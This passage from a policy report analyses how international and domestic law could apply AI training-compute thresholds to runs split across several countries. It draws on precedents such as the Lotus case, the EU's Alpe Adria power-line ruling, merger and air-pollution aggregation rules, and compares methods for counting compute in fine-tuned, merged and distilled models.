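| Three | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Four | None | No | No |

A single site still performs 50 times the draft treaty's low limit, so a party could act without knowing about the other sites. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, moving two sites outside the agreement would be enough to avoid it. Even the low limit could miss a site if the run were split unevenly, because a site that did half a percent of the run would perform only 10^24 FLOP.

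A party can regulate computing on its own soil without special justification. To close the gap shown in the table, it would also have to count the computing done elsewhere in the same training run, or regulate its own companies and citizens abroad.

### Counting the whole run from one site

International law gives states a lot of freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad, but a state can almost never enforce its laws in another country without that country's consent.

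The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French liner *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish steamer, which sank. *Dissenting Opinion by Lord Finlay* records that eight people drowned and that the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch when the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if international law gave it permission.

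The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, rejected that argument in 1927. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. At home, however, a state may apply its own law to events abroad unless some rule forbids it. The court also noted that many countries treat an offence as committed on their territory if one of its elements, especially its effects, took place there. The deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory.

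The vote was six to six, and the president's casting vote decided it. This makes the precedent look shakier than it is. Moore, in *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*, explains that he voted against the judgment only because of the particular Turkish statute involved, which covered crimes by foreigners abroad against Turks. He agreed with the majority that France had no exclusive right to try the officer. (Later treaties reversed the result for ship collisions, but lawyers still cite the general reasoning.)

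A country that hosted one of the four sites would have at least as good a claim as Turkey had, because a quarter of the training happens there and the site ends up with the finished model. The country could reasonably apply its limit to all 2 × 10^26 FLOP and penalise the local operator for taking part, but it couldn't send inspectors to the other three sites unless their governments agreed.

A 2018 ruling of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, is in one respect a closer precedent than the *Lotus* case, because it involved a treaty that one of the countries had not joined. That country, Myanmar, also refused to accept the court's jurisdiction, according to Amnesty International's *ICC advances towards investigating crimes committed against the Rohingya*. More than 725,000 Rohingya had fled Myanmar, many of them to Bangladesh, which is a member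 of the court.

Judges at the International Criminal Court ruled two to one that the court could hear a case about deportation. Crossing a border is an element of that crime, and the crossing took place partly in Bangladesh (ASIL, *International Criminal Court Rules Rohingya Deportation Case May Move Forward*, 2018). Vagias, in *Case No. ICC-RoC46(3)-01/18*, describes the ruling as covering crimes that occur only partly on a member's territory. The dissenting judge thought the court couldn't decide the question at that stage, but that the prosecutor could still ask to open an investigation (International Criminal Court, 2018).

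This is helpful to a drafter, but the comparison is imperfect because deportation to another country always involves crossing a border, whereas training a model above a limit need not. A drafter could supply the missing connection by making it an offence to contribute computation to a run whose total exceeds the limit, wherever the rest of the run takes place. Each site's contribution would then be a complete offence in the country where the site is located, and the foreign compute would matter only because it counts towards the run's total.

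But winning the legal argument might not stop the run. Suppose two of the four countries are parties to the agreement, and they shut down their sites after 50 days, when training is half complete. The other two sites already have complete copies of the model. They would need another 100 days to do the remaining 10^26 FLOP, so the run would finish on day 150 instead of day 100. To delay the run further, the parties would have to act before it started, which is a good reason to require approval in advance.

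### Following companies and citizens abroad

A state can also regulate its own nationals abroad. Even judges with a narrow view of jurisdiction accept this. Loder, another dissenter in the *Lotus* case, wrote that a state's criminal law may extend to crimes its nationals commit abroad, but not to what foreigners do on foreign soil.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to make the banned activities a crime and to extend that law to its nationals anywhere. An agreement on compute could do the same, so that an engineer from a party who worked on a prohibited run in a non-party would be breaking their home country's law. The party would usually have to wait until the engineer returned before it could act.

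But the duty to cover conduct abroad applies only to natural persons (human beings), so a drafter who copied the text exactly would leave out the companies that organise nearly all large training runs. The convention also requires parties to bind companies on their territory or otherwise under their jurisdiction, which would usually cover a head office that planned a foreign run. It would be less likely to cover a subsidiary set up in a non-party country, because international law generally treats a company as a national of the country where it is incorporated.

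The party could still regulate the parent by forbidding it to fund or direct the subsidiary's part of the run, or to accept the finished model. A new agreement should state this explicitly instead of relying on the word "jurisdiction".

Under Article I of the convention, parties undertake never to assist, encourage or induce "anyone" to do what the treaty bans, which includes non-parties and their companies. The same wording in a compute agreement would cover a cloud company that rented out chips for the training run, a bank that financed it and a consultant who fixed its software.

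Such a ban is harder to apply fairly to compute. Someone who helps make a chemical weapon can usually tell that it is illegal. Renting out 14,500 chips is ordinary business, and it would become illegal only because of what was happening at other sites, which the cloud company might not know about. An assistance rule would therefore need to specify what the company has to know, or what it has to ask before accepting a large job.

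### When only non-parties are involved

How much a party can do depends on what still connects the run to it:

| Remaining connection to a party | What the party can act on |
|---|---|
| One of the sites | The site, its operator and its records |
| The developer's head office | The company, its managers and its money |
| Some of the engineers | Those who are its citizens, mostly once they return |
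| A supplier of chips or cloud services | Future deliveries, repairs and contracts |
| None | Nothing directly, except by putting pressure on the host state |

If a company from a country outside the agreement trains a model using its own staff and chips in such countries, no party has a site to close or a national to prosecute. A domestic law such as the EU AI Act could still apply if the company later put the model on the market in the EU, but by then the training would be over. If the company used the model only at home, the law would not have that basis to apply.

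This problem has already arisen with nuclear weapons. Almost every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea withdrew. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. A state leaving to train a banned model would be unlikely to cooperate, and the four-country run takes only 100 days.

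Restricting chip supply is probably the strongest remaining way to limit training at sites outside an agreement. Under the draft treaty, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties. This could work because few companies make these products. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential for producing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that concentrating chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

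They also recommend tracking chips as well as data centres, because distributed training could let several sites with about 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. Inspectors who looked only for very big buildings could miss such a run. But a supply ban has no immediate effect on chips that a non-party already owns, and those chips typically remain useful for a few years, long enough for many 100-day runs. China is also developing its own chip supply chain, which is one reason an agreement without China would be much weaker.

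Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to join such a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear energy. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Other governments that can't or won't join an agreement on compute might accept a similar arrangement for particular sites.

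Cloud services involve more of a trade-off. The draft would let customers in non-parties rent chips located in parties, under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues mention that parties could ban this if necessary. Allowing it seems sensible in one respect, because a developer who rents these chips is using a site that the party can inspect and switch off, and has less reason to buy its own.

The reverse case, where a cloud company from a country in the agreement owns a data centre in one outside it, is harder. The company's home government could order it to refuse a customer or hand over information, but inspectors couldn't enter the building unless the host country allowed it.

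### The risk of conflict

One objection is that other states can make the same claims. If a party may regulate the whole run because a quarter of it is on its soil, so may each of the other three countries, including any that want the run to succeed. One government could order the developer to disclose its records while another made disclosure a crime. European companies already face a similar conflict, because since 1996 an EU law has forbidden them to comply with certain American sanctions. A government that resented a party's claim to regulate the whole run might also become less willing to join the agreement.

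The objection is much stronger against some of these powers than others. A party can count foreign compute when deciding what its own site may do without giving orders to anyone abroad, and the foreign sites remain free to carry on without that site. The same is true when a party tells its own companies not to supply chips or money. Both powers fit even Loder's strict view, because they bind only the party's nationals and people on its territory. Conflict is much more likely if the party tries to punish foreigners for work that was legal where they did it, or demands records that another country's law protects. A drafter could leave out those last two powers and still reach any run that had a site, a head office or an important supplier in a party.

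Leaving them out would also mean accepting that the agreement couldn't stop a run with no such connection. Scher and colleagues won't accept that, because they believe superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Their draft starts with sanctions and visa bans but allows sabotage and military strikes on data centres as a last resort, including in countries that haven't joined. The parties would promise not to treat such a strike as aggression.

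That promise wouldn't bind the country under attack. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to a case where "an armed attack occurs". A training run isn't an armed attack, and states disagree about how far the right extends to threats that haven't materialised. The treaty couldn't settle that disagreement for a state that hadn't signed it.

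The parties could lower the risk by giving non-parties a way to respond before anyone acted. The draft already has a procedure for disputes between parties, in which a government has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. The parties could offer the same procedure to a non-party that hosted a suspicious site. A government with an innocent explanation would have good reason to use it.

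## How do other laws deal with activities cut into small parts?

Legislators usually deal with splitting by writing an aggregation rule, which sets out the parts that officials must add together before applying a threshold. US bank reporting, EU environmental assessment, EU merger control and US air-pollution law all have one. These rules differ a lot in how the parts must be linked, so a split that avoids one rule can fail to avoid another. The nearest parallel to a training run divided between countries is a 2009 ruling on a power line between Italy and Austria. The whole line exceeded the legal threshold, but the Austrian part was below it.

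### Cash deposits

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer with $27,000 might try to avoid the report by making three deposits of $9,000. Treasury regulations address the simplest version of this by requiring a bank to add up all the cash deposits at its US branches in a single business day that it knows were made by or for the same person.

Three deposits at three branches of one bank on Monday would therefore trigger a report, but deposits spread over Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday would not. Deposits at three different banks on Monday would not trigger one either, because no bank would receive more than $9,000.

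A separate criminal offence covers those gaps. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids various ways of avoiding a report if a person uses them "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. The offence has no time window and can apply even when the money is legal. The Federal Criminal Attorneys' *Title 31 U.S. Code 5324*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of a man who is owed $12,000 and asks a friend to pay him in three cash instalments so that he won't have to report it. Both could face charges. According to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

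Purpose is hard to prove. A shopkeeper who banks $9,000 in takings every evening commits no offence, although the deposits look the same as those of someone splitting up a larger sum to avoid the reporting rule. The Supreme Court made the proof harder in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000, and staff told him about the reporting rule. He then took the casino's limousine from bank to bank, buying a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each. The court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, so prosecutors now only have to prove that the person knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid it.

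A one-day window would not work for training compute. The four-country run performs 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day across all its sites, so no single day comes close to 10^26. Cash reporting also relies on banks, which handle the money and must know who their customers are. A cloud company could do the same for rented chips, but no such intermediary exists when a developer uses its own. Ratzlaf also had no reason to visit so many banks except to avoid the reports, whereas a developer may have split its run because the local grid was full.

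### The power line between Italy and Austria

EU law requires national authorities to assess the environmental effects of certain large projects before approving them. An earlier version of this law, Directive 85/337, listed projects that always needed this assessment, including overhead power lines of at least 220 kilovolts and more than 15 km long.

*Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a 220-kilovolt power line that an Italian company, Alpe Adria Energia, wanted to build between the Italian and Austrian grids. About 41 km of the line would be in Italy and 7.4 km in the Austrian province of Carinthia.

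Carinthia's government decided in 2007 that the line needed no assessment there, because the Austrian part was shorter than 15 km. The directive had no express rule on cross-border projects, so the province argued that each country could apply its own law to its own section. Carinthia's environmental ombudsman appealed, and an Austrian tribunal referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The court ruled against the province. Its reasoning went like this:

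1. The whole line is 48.4 km long, so it is the kind of project on the directive's list.
2. Terms in an EU law have the same meaning in every member state, unless that law refers to national law for their meaning. Judges have to interpret them in the light of the law's purpose.
3. The directive's purpose is to have authorities assess projects that are likely to have significant environmental effects. It concerns the overall effects of a project, whether or not the project crosses a border.
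4. Splitting a project can't remove the duty to assess it if the parts together are likely to have such effects.
5. The lack of an express rule on cross-border projects therefore doesn't exempt them. The directive would lose much of its effect if a country could ignore the part of a project in another member state.

The CJEU added that Austria had to assess the project "in its own territory". The project's full length of 48.4 km determined whether Austria had this duty, but the ruling gave Austria no power over the Italian section.

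The court's decision did not depend on motive. A line connecting two national grids has to cross the border somewhere, and the court did not find that Alpe Adria chose its route to avoid an assessment.

In one respect the case was easier than a split training run. The Italian section was well over 15 km by itself, so Italy would have had to assess it anyway. Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer (2009), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer*, the independent advice that the court receives before it decides, raised a more worrying case. If a 29 km line had 14.5 km in each country, neither country would assess any of it. The four-country run is in that position under a limit of 10^26 FLOP:

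| Project | Limit | Whole | Largest national part | Would any country act if each counted only its own part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpe Adria's line | 15 km | 48.4 km | 41 km | Yes, Italy |
| The Advocate General's example | 15 km | 29 km | 14.5 km | No |
| The four-country run | 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | No |

Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer describes earlier cases in which the court rejected other kinds of splitting. Spain had failed to assess a 13 km stretch of railway, arguing that it was too short to be part of a "long-distance" line. The stretch belonged to a 251 km route along the Mediterranean coast, and the court said that accepting the argument would let authorities exempt any long railway by building it in short sections. Another case concerned Liège airport in Belgium, which was expanding without lengthening its runway. The directive covered the construction of airports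 with runways of at least 2,100 metres, and the court held that other building work could fall under it if the work amounted to a modification of the airport.

The biggest weakness of the parallel with compute rules is that the same directive bound both Italy and Austria, and the same court had authority over both. The directive also had a procedure for countries to exchange information about projects with effects across a border. The court didn't have to decide what would apply if the other 41 km had been in Switzerland, which isn't an EU member. The ruling is therefore good support for counting a whole training run across countries that are party to one agreement, but much weaker support for including sites in countries outside it.

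Besides the 15 km limit, the directive imposed a general duty to assess projects with significant effects, and the court relied heavily on that duty. A compute law that contained only a threshold would give a court less reason to treat the parts of a split training run as a single run.

It is also easier to prove that a power line has been split into parts than that a training run has. The developer of a power line has to show officials where it will go, and once it is built, anyone can follow the pylons across the border. An inspector at one site of a training run can't see where the other sites are. Half a power line is also useless, whereas a site in a split run usually holds the whole model and could finish the training alone, given enough time.

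### Mergers in instalments

The European Commission reviews mergers and takeovers, which EU law calls concentrations, if the companies are big enough. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), the main threshold has two parts. The companies must have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. (There is an exception for companies that do most of their EU business in the same country, and an alternative test with lower figures.)

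When a company sells only part of its business, only that part's turnover counts on the seller's side. The parties could therefore stay below the threshold by splitting a deal. Suppose a very large company buys three businesses from the same seller, each with EU turnover of €90 million. Each purchase would be below the threshold, but the combined turnover of €270 million would be above it.

The regulation therefore treats such purchases as one if they take place between the same parties within two years. The European Commission (2008) explains in a notice on its jurisdiction that the rule is meant to stop companies from breaking up a sale to avoid review, but officials don't have to prove that the companies had this aim. The purchases don't have to be in the same industry or depend on each other. The Commission cites Volkswagen's purchase of Rolls-Royce and Cosworth in 1998 as an example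 of simultaneous deals that count as one.

The Commission can also combine deals that are interdependent, meaning the companies would not have made one without the other. This test comes from the regulation's definition of a concentration, and an EU court applied it in 2006 in *Cementbouw*, a case about Dutch building-materials companies. The clearest evidence is a contract that makes each deal conditional on the other. Without one, officials can look at the companies' own statements, their economic aims and whether they signed the agreements at the same time. The Commission can combine the deals only if the same company or companies end up in control of everything.

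Companies can't avoid these rules just by using subsidiaries. The Council of the European Union requires officials to add up the turnover of a company, its parents, its subsidiaries and its parents' other subsidiaries. Owning more than half of a company's capital or having the right to manage its affairs is enough to bring it into the group. California's SB 53 has no such rule for compute.

If the merging companies jointly own another business, the regulation divides that business's turnover from third parties equally between them. Dividing the compute of a joint training run in this way could leave every partner below the threshold, even if the whole run exceeded it.

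The two-year rule would be a poor template for compute thresholds for two other reasons. It links deals only when the same parties are on both sides, so it wouldn't link an organiser's chip rentals from four unrelated cloud companies. It would also add together the compute used for unrelated models. A developer that trained three unrelated models in two years, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP for each, would reach a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over California's limit even though each model is well below it.

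When the law treats several deals as one merger, that merger legally arises on the date of the last deal, by which time the companies may have completed the others. The Commission can order companies to undo a merger, but a regulator can't count on undoing a training run, because copies of the model may already be in several countries.

### Air pollution and the meaning of "adjacent"

In the United States, a factory or other facility that emits, or could emit, at least 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant generally counts as a "major source" and needs an operating permit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adds up the emissions of separate facilities only if they belong to the same broad industry, are under common control, and are on properties that touch or are "adjacent".

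The last condition decided *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (Suhrheinrich, 2012), a dispute in Michigan. Summit owned a plant that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. The gas came through Summit's own pipelines from about 100 wells between 500 feet and eight miles away. The plant emitted just under 100 tons a year, and adding the emissions of any one well would have brought the total above 100 tons.

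Everyone agreed that the plant and the wells had the same owner and were in the same industry. The EPA argued that they were also adjacent, because they worked together to produce a single product. Its lawyers said that whether a mile is close depends on the activity, such as driving that distance or throwing a softball that far. The appeals court disagreed by two votes to one, holding that "adjacent" refers to physical distance and that a working relationship can't make distant places adjacent. It sent the case back to the EPA to decide whether the wells were close enough to the plant.

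Before this case, the EPA had often interpreted "adjacent" broadly. Suhrheinrich lists a pump station and a production site that the EPA had treated as one source although they were 21.5 miles apart, on opposite sides of a lake. The head of the EPA's air office abandoned that approach for every industry except oil and gas in a memo, *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal, 2019). The EPA now considers only whether the properties are close together, without setting a fixed distance. State authorities don't have to follow the memo. Under a separate rule, oil and gas sites are adjacent if they share equipment and are within a quarter of a mile of each other.

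When the EPA wrote the three conditions in 1980, it considered a test of how closely facilities work together but rejected it, fearing that it would lead to "numerous, fine-grained analyses". Officials later began using such a test anyway, and Idsal writes that it led to the analyses the EPA had feared.

In 2018 the EPA also changed how it interprets "control", in a letter about a landfill and a plant that processed its gas. Common control now depends on whether one company can dictate the other's decisions relevant to pollution rules, so doing business together isn't enough. EPA's *Single Source Determination* lists the letter among the agency's past decisions.

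Companies can legally plan around conditions like these. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, updated in October 2026, still directs developers to the 2019 memo. In *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, Nasi and Wussow (2026) advise data-centre developers who want their own power plants to pay close attention to location and ownership. They write that these choices can decide whether a project needs a minor permit or a review that takes years.

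An adjacency condition would make an aggregation rule for distributed training almost worthless, since the sites are far apart by definition. Google's campuses 15 miles apart around Omaha might well count as separate, and sites in four countries certainly would. Linking them by fibre would not make them adjacent, just as pipelines did not make Summit's sites adjacent. The condition suits a law about factories because it keeps the EPA from treating everything along a pipeline as one plant, but the risks from an AI model don't depend on how far apart the chips were during training.

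The 100-ton limit is also a yearly rate based on what a facility could emit, which makes it more like a cluster threshold than a run threshold. Someone defining which chips form one cluster could therefore learn more from it, mainly about what to avoid.

### What can link the parts?

These laws use six kinds of link between them, and each has a typical weakness:

| Link | Where it appears | How a split can defeat it |
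|---|---|---|
| Same actor | Bank reporting, mergers, air pollution | Independent partners each take a part |
| Same purpose (the parts belong to one project or plan) | Environmental assessment, interdependent mergers | Each part also makes sense by itself |
| Time window | One business day for banks, two years for mergers | The parties wait |
| Physical closeness | Air pollution | The operator builds further away |
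| Functional connection | The EPA's former approach to air pollution | The parties dispute how much connection is enough |
| Intent to evade | The structuring offence | The split has an ordinary reason too |

"Same purpose" and "intent to evade" are easy to confuse. Alpe Adria's two sections had the same purpose of carrying electricity between the grids, but that doesn't mean the company intended to evade anything. Officials can often tell from plans and contracts what the parts are for, but to prove intent they also need evidence of why someone divided the project.

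How a law combines the links matters as much as which ones it uses. US air-pollution law treats two facilities as one only if they meet all three of its conditions, so an operator can keep them separate by failing any one. EU merger law lets officials combine deals that either were made within two years or depend on each other. Bank law also has two routes, a daily total and a structuring offence for people who spread their deposits over several days or banks. Laws with alternative routes are harder to plan around, because a company that avoids one route can still be caught by the other.

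Fixed limits such as one day or a quarter of a mile are easy to apply, and honest companies can tell whether a rule covers them. But companies that want to avoid the rule can also work out exactly how long to wait or how far away to build. Broader tests such as "one project" remove that certainty, but they lead to more disputes like the one over Summit's wells.

The structuring offence is the only one of these rules that requires proof of intent, and the only one under which someone can be imprisoned just for splitting. The others lead to an assessment, a merger review or a permit, and they apply even to companies that had good reasons for dividing their activities. A compute law could make the same distinction. It could add up sites regardless of motive when the result is a duty to notify or undergo review, and require proof of intent only for criminal punishment.

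## How could a threshold add up the parts of a run?

The best starting point for a run threshold is to add up all the computation that went into one model, regardless of who did it or where. For the four-country run, that gives 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and setting up a subsidiary or moving a site wouldn't change the total. But developers now pass models to one another, merge them and train them on text generated by other models, so a drafter has to decide how far back to count. Casper (2025) argues that compute thresholds are only practical if regulators have clear accounting standards.

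An aggregation rule has to settle five things:

- what it counts, such as the operations used for a model or the capacity of a group of chips
- what links two parts, such as a shared model, a shared owner or a network connection
- how far apart in time the parts can be and still count together
- who has to report the total
- whether it matters why someone divided the work.

### The basic sum

For a run threshold, the natural link is the finished set of parameters, also called weights. The total is

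training compute of a model = Σ_k Σ_i C(k, i)

where C(k, i) is the number of operations at site i in training stage k that contributed to those weights. The two Σ signs mean "add up over all stages and all sites".

Suppose the organiser of the four-country run then trains the model with reinforcement learning. A site in one country uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate attempts at tasks, and a site in another uses 10^25 FLOP to update the parameters. The total is 4 × (5 × 10^25) + 3 × 10^25 + 10^25, or 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule needs no time window, because all work that contributed to the weights counts, however long ago it took place.

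The sites also have to count compute in the same way. A 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, compared estimates based on chips and running time with estimates based on parameters and tokens. The two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study recommends that developers report both and that the regulator use their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the estimates were 1.2 × 10^26 and 8.5 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.01 × 10^26, just over California's limit. The European Commission lets providers choose their method, so when the two estimates fall on either side of its threshold, the choice could decide whether the model exceeds it.

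Comparing the two figures also gives a rough check for missing sites, because the parameter formula covers the whole run and the chip figures cover only the declared sites. The check is weak, though. If the organiser left out one of the four sites, the chip total would fall from 2 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26, a gap no bigger than the usual disagreement between the two methods.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. In the technical *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, an essay on limiting AI, Anthony Aguirre proposes that whoever has custody of the hardware, as well as the developer, report the total computation performed on it. For a run split across sites, the organiser could report the total and each site's operator its own part.

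### Four possible rules

Adding by model is not the only option. A drafter could choose among four rules:

- By model: add all the computation that contributed to one set of weights.
- By developer: add what one company and its affiliates used to train a model.
- By cloud customer: add all the large jobs that one customer runs at any cloud company within a set period.
- By connected hardware: add the capacity of all chips that work together, whatever they compute.

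The table applies a limit of 10^26 FLOP to the first three and the first section's hypothetical limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents to the last. The joint venture has two equal partners. The volunteer network has 10,000 equal contributors and does as much computation as the four-country run, which makes it far larger than any real network.

| Rule | Four-country run, one developer | Joint venture | Volunteer network |
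|---|---|---|---|
| By model | 2 × 10^26, over | 2 × 10^26, over | 2 × 10^26, over, but with no obvious party to report it |
| By developer | 2 × 10^26, over | 10^26 each, not over | 2 × 10^22 each, not over |
| By cloud customer | Over if the developer rents all four sites | 10^26 each at most, not over | Little or nothing to count |
| By connected hardware | 58,000 chips, over if joint work links them; 14,500 per site if not | The same | 58,000 chips if joint work links them; about 6 each if not |

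Only the first rule gives the right total in all three cases, but it doesn't identify who has to act on it. The developer rule does, and a drafter could correct its total for the joint venture by treating partners as one developer, as New York's law does. Counting affiliates also helps in deciding who can bear heavier duties. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a federal bill whose July version defines a frontier model by its training compute. To decide whether a company is a large developer, the bill then adds up the AI development spending of the company and its affiliates over 36 months.

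A workable combination would use the model's total compute to decide whether the limit applies, and an ordered list to decide who reports. The duty would fall first on the organiser or, if there were none, on every participant who contributed more than a set share of the compute, such as a tenth. In a network of 10,000 equal contributors, nobody would come near a tenth, so the list could end with whoever runs the software that merges the updates. A fully decentralised network might have no such person, in which case the limit could apply without anyone being required to report.

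Cloud companies can apply the cloud-customer rule without the developer's help, but it fails completely when developers use their own chips. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how the rule could work if fewer than ten companies can host frontier runs and all of them identify their customers. Jobs would become reportable well below the legal limit, at 10^24 FLOP for a limit of 10^26. A customer would have to cut the four-country run into more than 200 equal parts to keep each one below that level. Kryś and colleagues point out that parallel parts would be hard to spot unless the cloud companies shared information.

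A rule based on customers also needs a time window. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants a new model within about 18 months, and that a delay of three years or more would make an evasive run harmless because other developers would have advanced by then. But a rule with a long window also counts unrelated work. Their method adds up jobs that run one after another even if nothing connects them, so a company that trained three different models in a row might be inspected. That seems acceptable for an inspection, but the company should be able to end it by showing that the models are separate.

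Counting connected hardware works best with a low limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. These four prohibit runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of them also require registration or monitoring of clusters, starting at 16, about 100 and about 1,000 H100s. Each site in the four-country run has 14,500, so its operator would have to register under any of the three, and officials would not first have to prove that the sites belonged together.

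### Further training by someone else

A threshold that counts all the compute used to produce a set of weights would include compute used by earlier developers. Epoch AI already counts this way in its database of AI models. According to *Estimation*, its guide to the database, a model's total includes the compute used to train any pretrained model that its developer built on, and a separate column records fine-tuning compute.

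As a legal rule, this would put duties on the wrong people. Anyone who downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends an afternoon fine-tuning it has a model over California's limit. The law therefore needs a second test, based on how much the newcomer added. There are at least three candidates:

- The EU's guidelines use a third of the original compute.
- *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* recommends counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original. The paper estimates that general performance improves by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, at 14.4%.
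- SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP, together with a cost of more than $10 million.

For an original model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the 15% test and the fixed figure both give 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For larger models, the 15% test gives a higher figure. If the original took 10^27 FLOP, an outsider could add 3 × 10^26 and still be under a third of the original's compute, although that addition alone is three times California's limit. A percentage test should therefore also have a fixed ceiling.

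The other weakness is the relay described earlier, in which each developer adds less than a third. A drafter could close this gap by counting all the compute added since the last reported version. If that version took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and each later developer added 1.6 × 10^25, the second would bring the additions to 3.2 × 10^25, more than half of the reported figure, and would have to report. This only works if developers publish a running total with the weights, because the second developer needs to know how much the first one added.

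### Merging separately trained models

In DiLoCo the sites merge their work throughout the run. A developer could instead wait until the end. Suppose it trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sends a copy to each of four countries. Each site trains its copy on different material, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then averages the four results. There are three ways to count this:

| Method | Calculation (× 10^25 FLOP) | Total |
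|---|---|---|
| Add the full totals of the four models | 4 × (5 + 2) | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Count the shared base once and add the rest | 5 + (4 × 2) | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Take the largest of the four models | 5 + 2 | 7 × 10^25 |

The top row counts the base four times, although the developer trained it once. The middle row matches the formula, and Erben and colleagues recommend it for merged models.

However, they recommend the bottom row when a developer uses existing models as components of a bigger one, because combining models mostly pools abilities they already have. If ten models took 10^25 FLOP each, the combination would count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of anyone doing it.

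This exception is too generous for a split run. Four sites could each train a model from scratch with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and combine the models at the end, and the count would still be 5 × 10^25. The Commission's guidelines avoid this problem by adding up the compute used to train all the models whose weights are combined. The combined model is probably less capable than the full sum suggests. But a threshold only selects models for a closer look, and in the EU a provider can contest its model's classification.

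Late merging also matters because it is hard to notice. Seferis and Fist say their approach would fail only in this case, since sites that train almost independently exchange almost no data. It isn't yet clear that late merging works for frontier models.

A developer might also keep four models separate instead of merging them, and send each user's question to whichever model suits it best. The system then has no single set of weights, so the formula gives four totals. Erben and colleagues would not add these totals together, because such a system can usually do little that its best model can't. A drafter who disagreed would have to regulate the product that customers use as well as the model.

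### Learning from another model's output

Developers often train a model on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. For example, a "teacher" model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might write a trillion tokens for a smaller "student". If the teacher has 580 billion parameters, writing them takes about 2 × (5.8 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's own training then takes 5 × 10^25. Its total depends heavily on whose definition applies:

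| What counts | Proposed by | Student's total |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | Erben and colleagues, for reusable data | 5 × 10^25 |
| Writing the text as well, unless it is public | European Commission | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher as well | Keep the Future Human | 2.5 × 10^26 |

Erben and colleagues compare reusable synthetic text to text written by people, which nobody counts toward a compute threshold, and point out that an auditor can't easily tell where a data set came from. They admit that their approach is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

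Aguirre proposes the broadest definition, which counts every computation whose result could have changed what the model produces, including the training of a teacher model and of that teacher's own teacher. The chain stops only where a person has significantly changed the material. The principle is appealing but would be very hard to apply. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, and if a hundred small students were trained from one large teacher, the teacher's 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be added to the total for each of them.

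*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* takes a middle course and suggests assuming that reusing a model cuts the computation a developer needs by up to a factor of ten. The student in the example might then count as 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But this count relies on an estimate of the computation the developer avoided, which no inspector can measure.

The Commission's count seems the best compromise for most purposes. It is weakest in Harned's scenario, where a developer keeps the teacher model off the EU market. A law that applies to training itself would cover that teacher anyway, so leaving its compute out of the student's total would matter little. If a law's duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the market, its drafters have more reason to count a teacher that the same developer trained.

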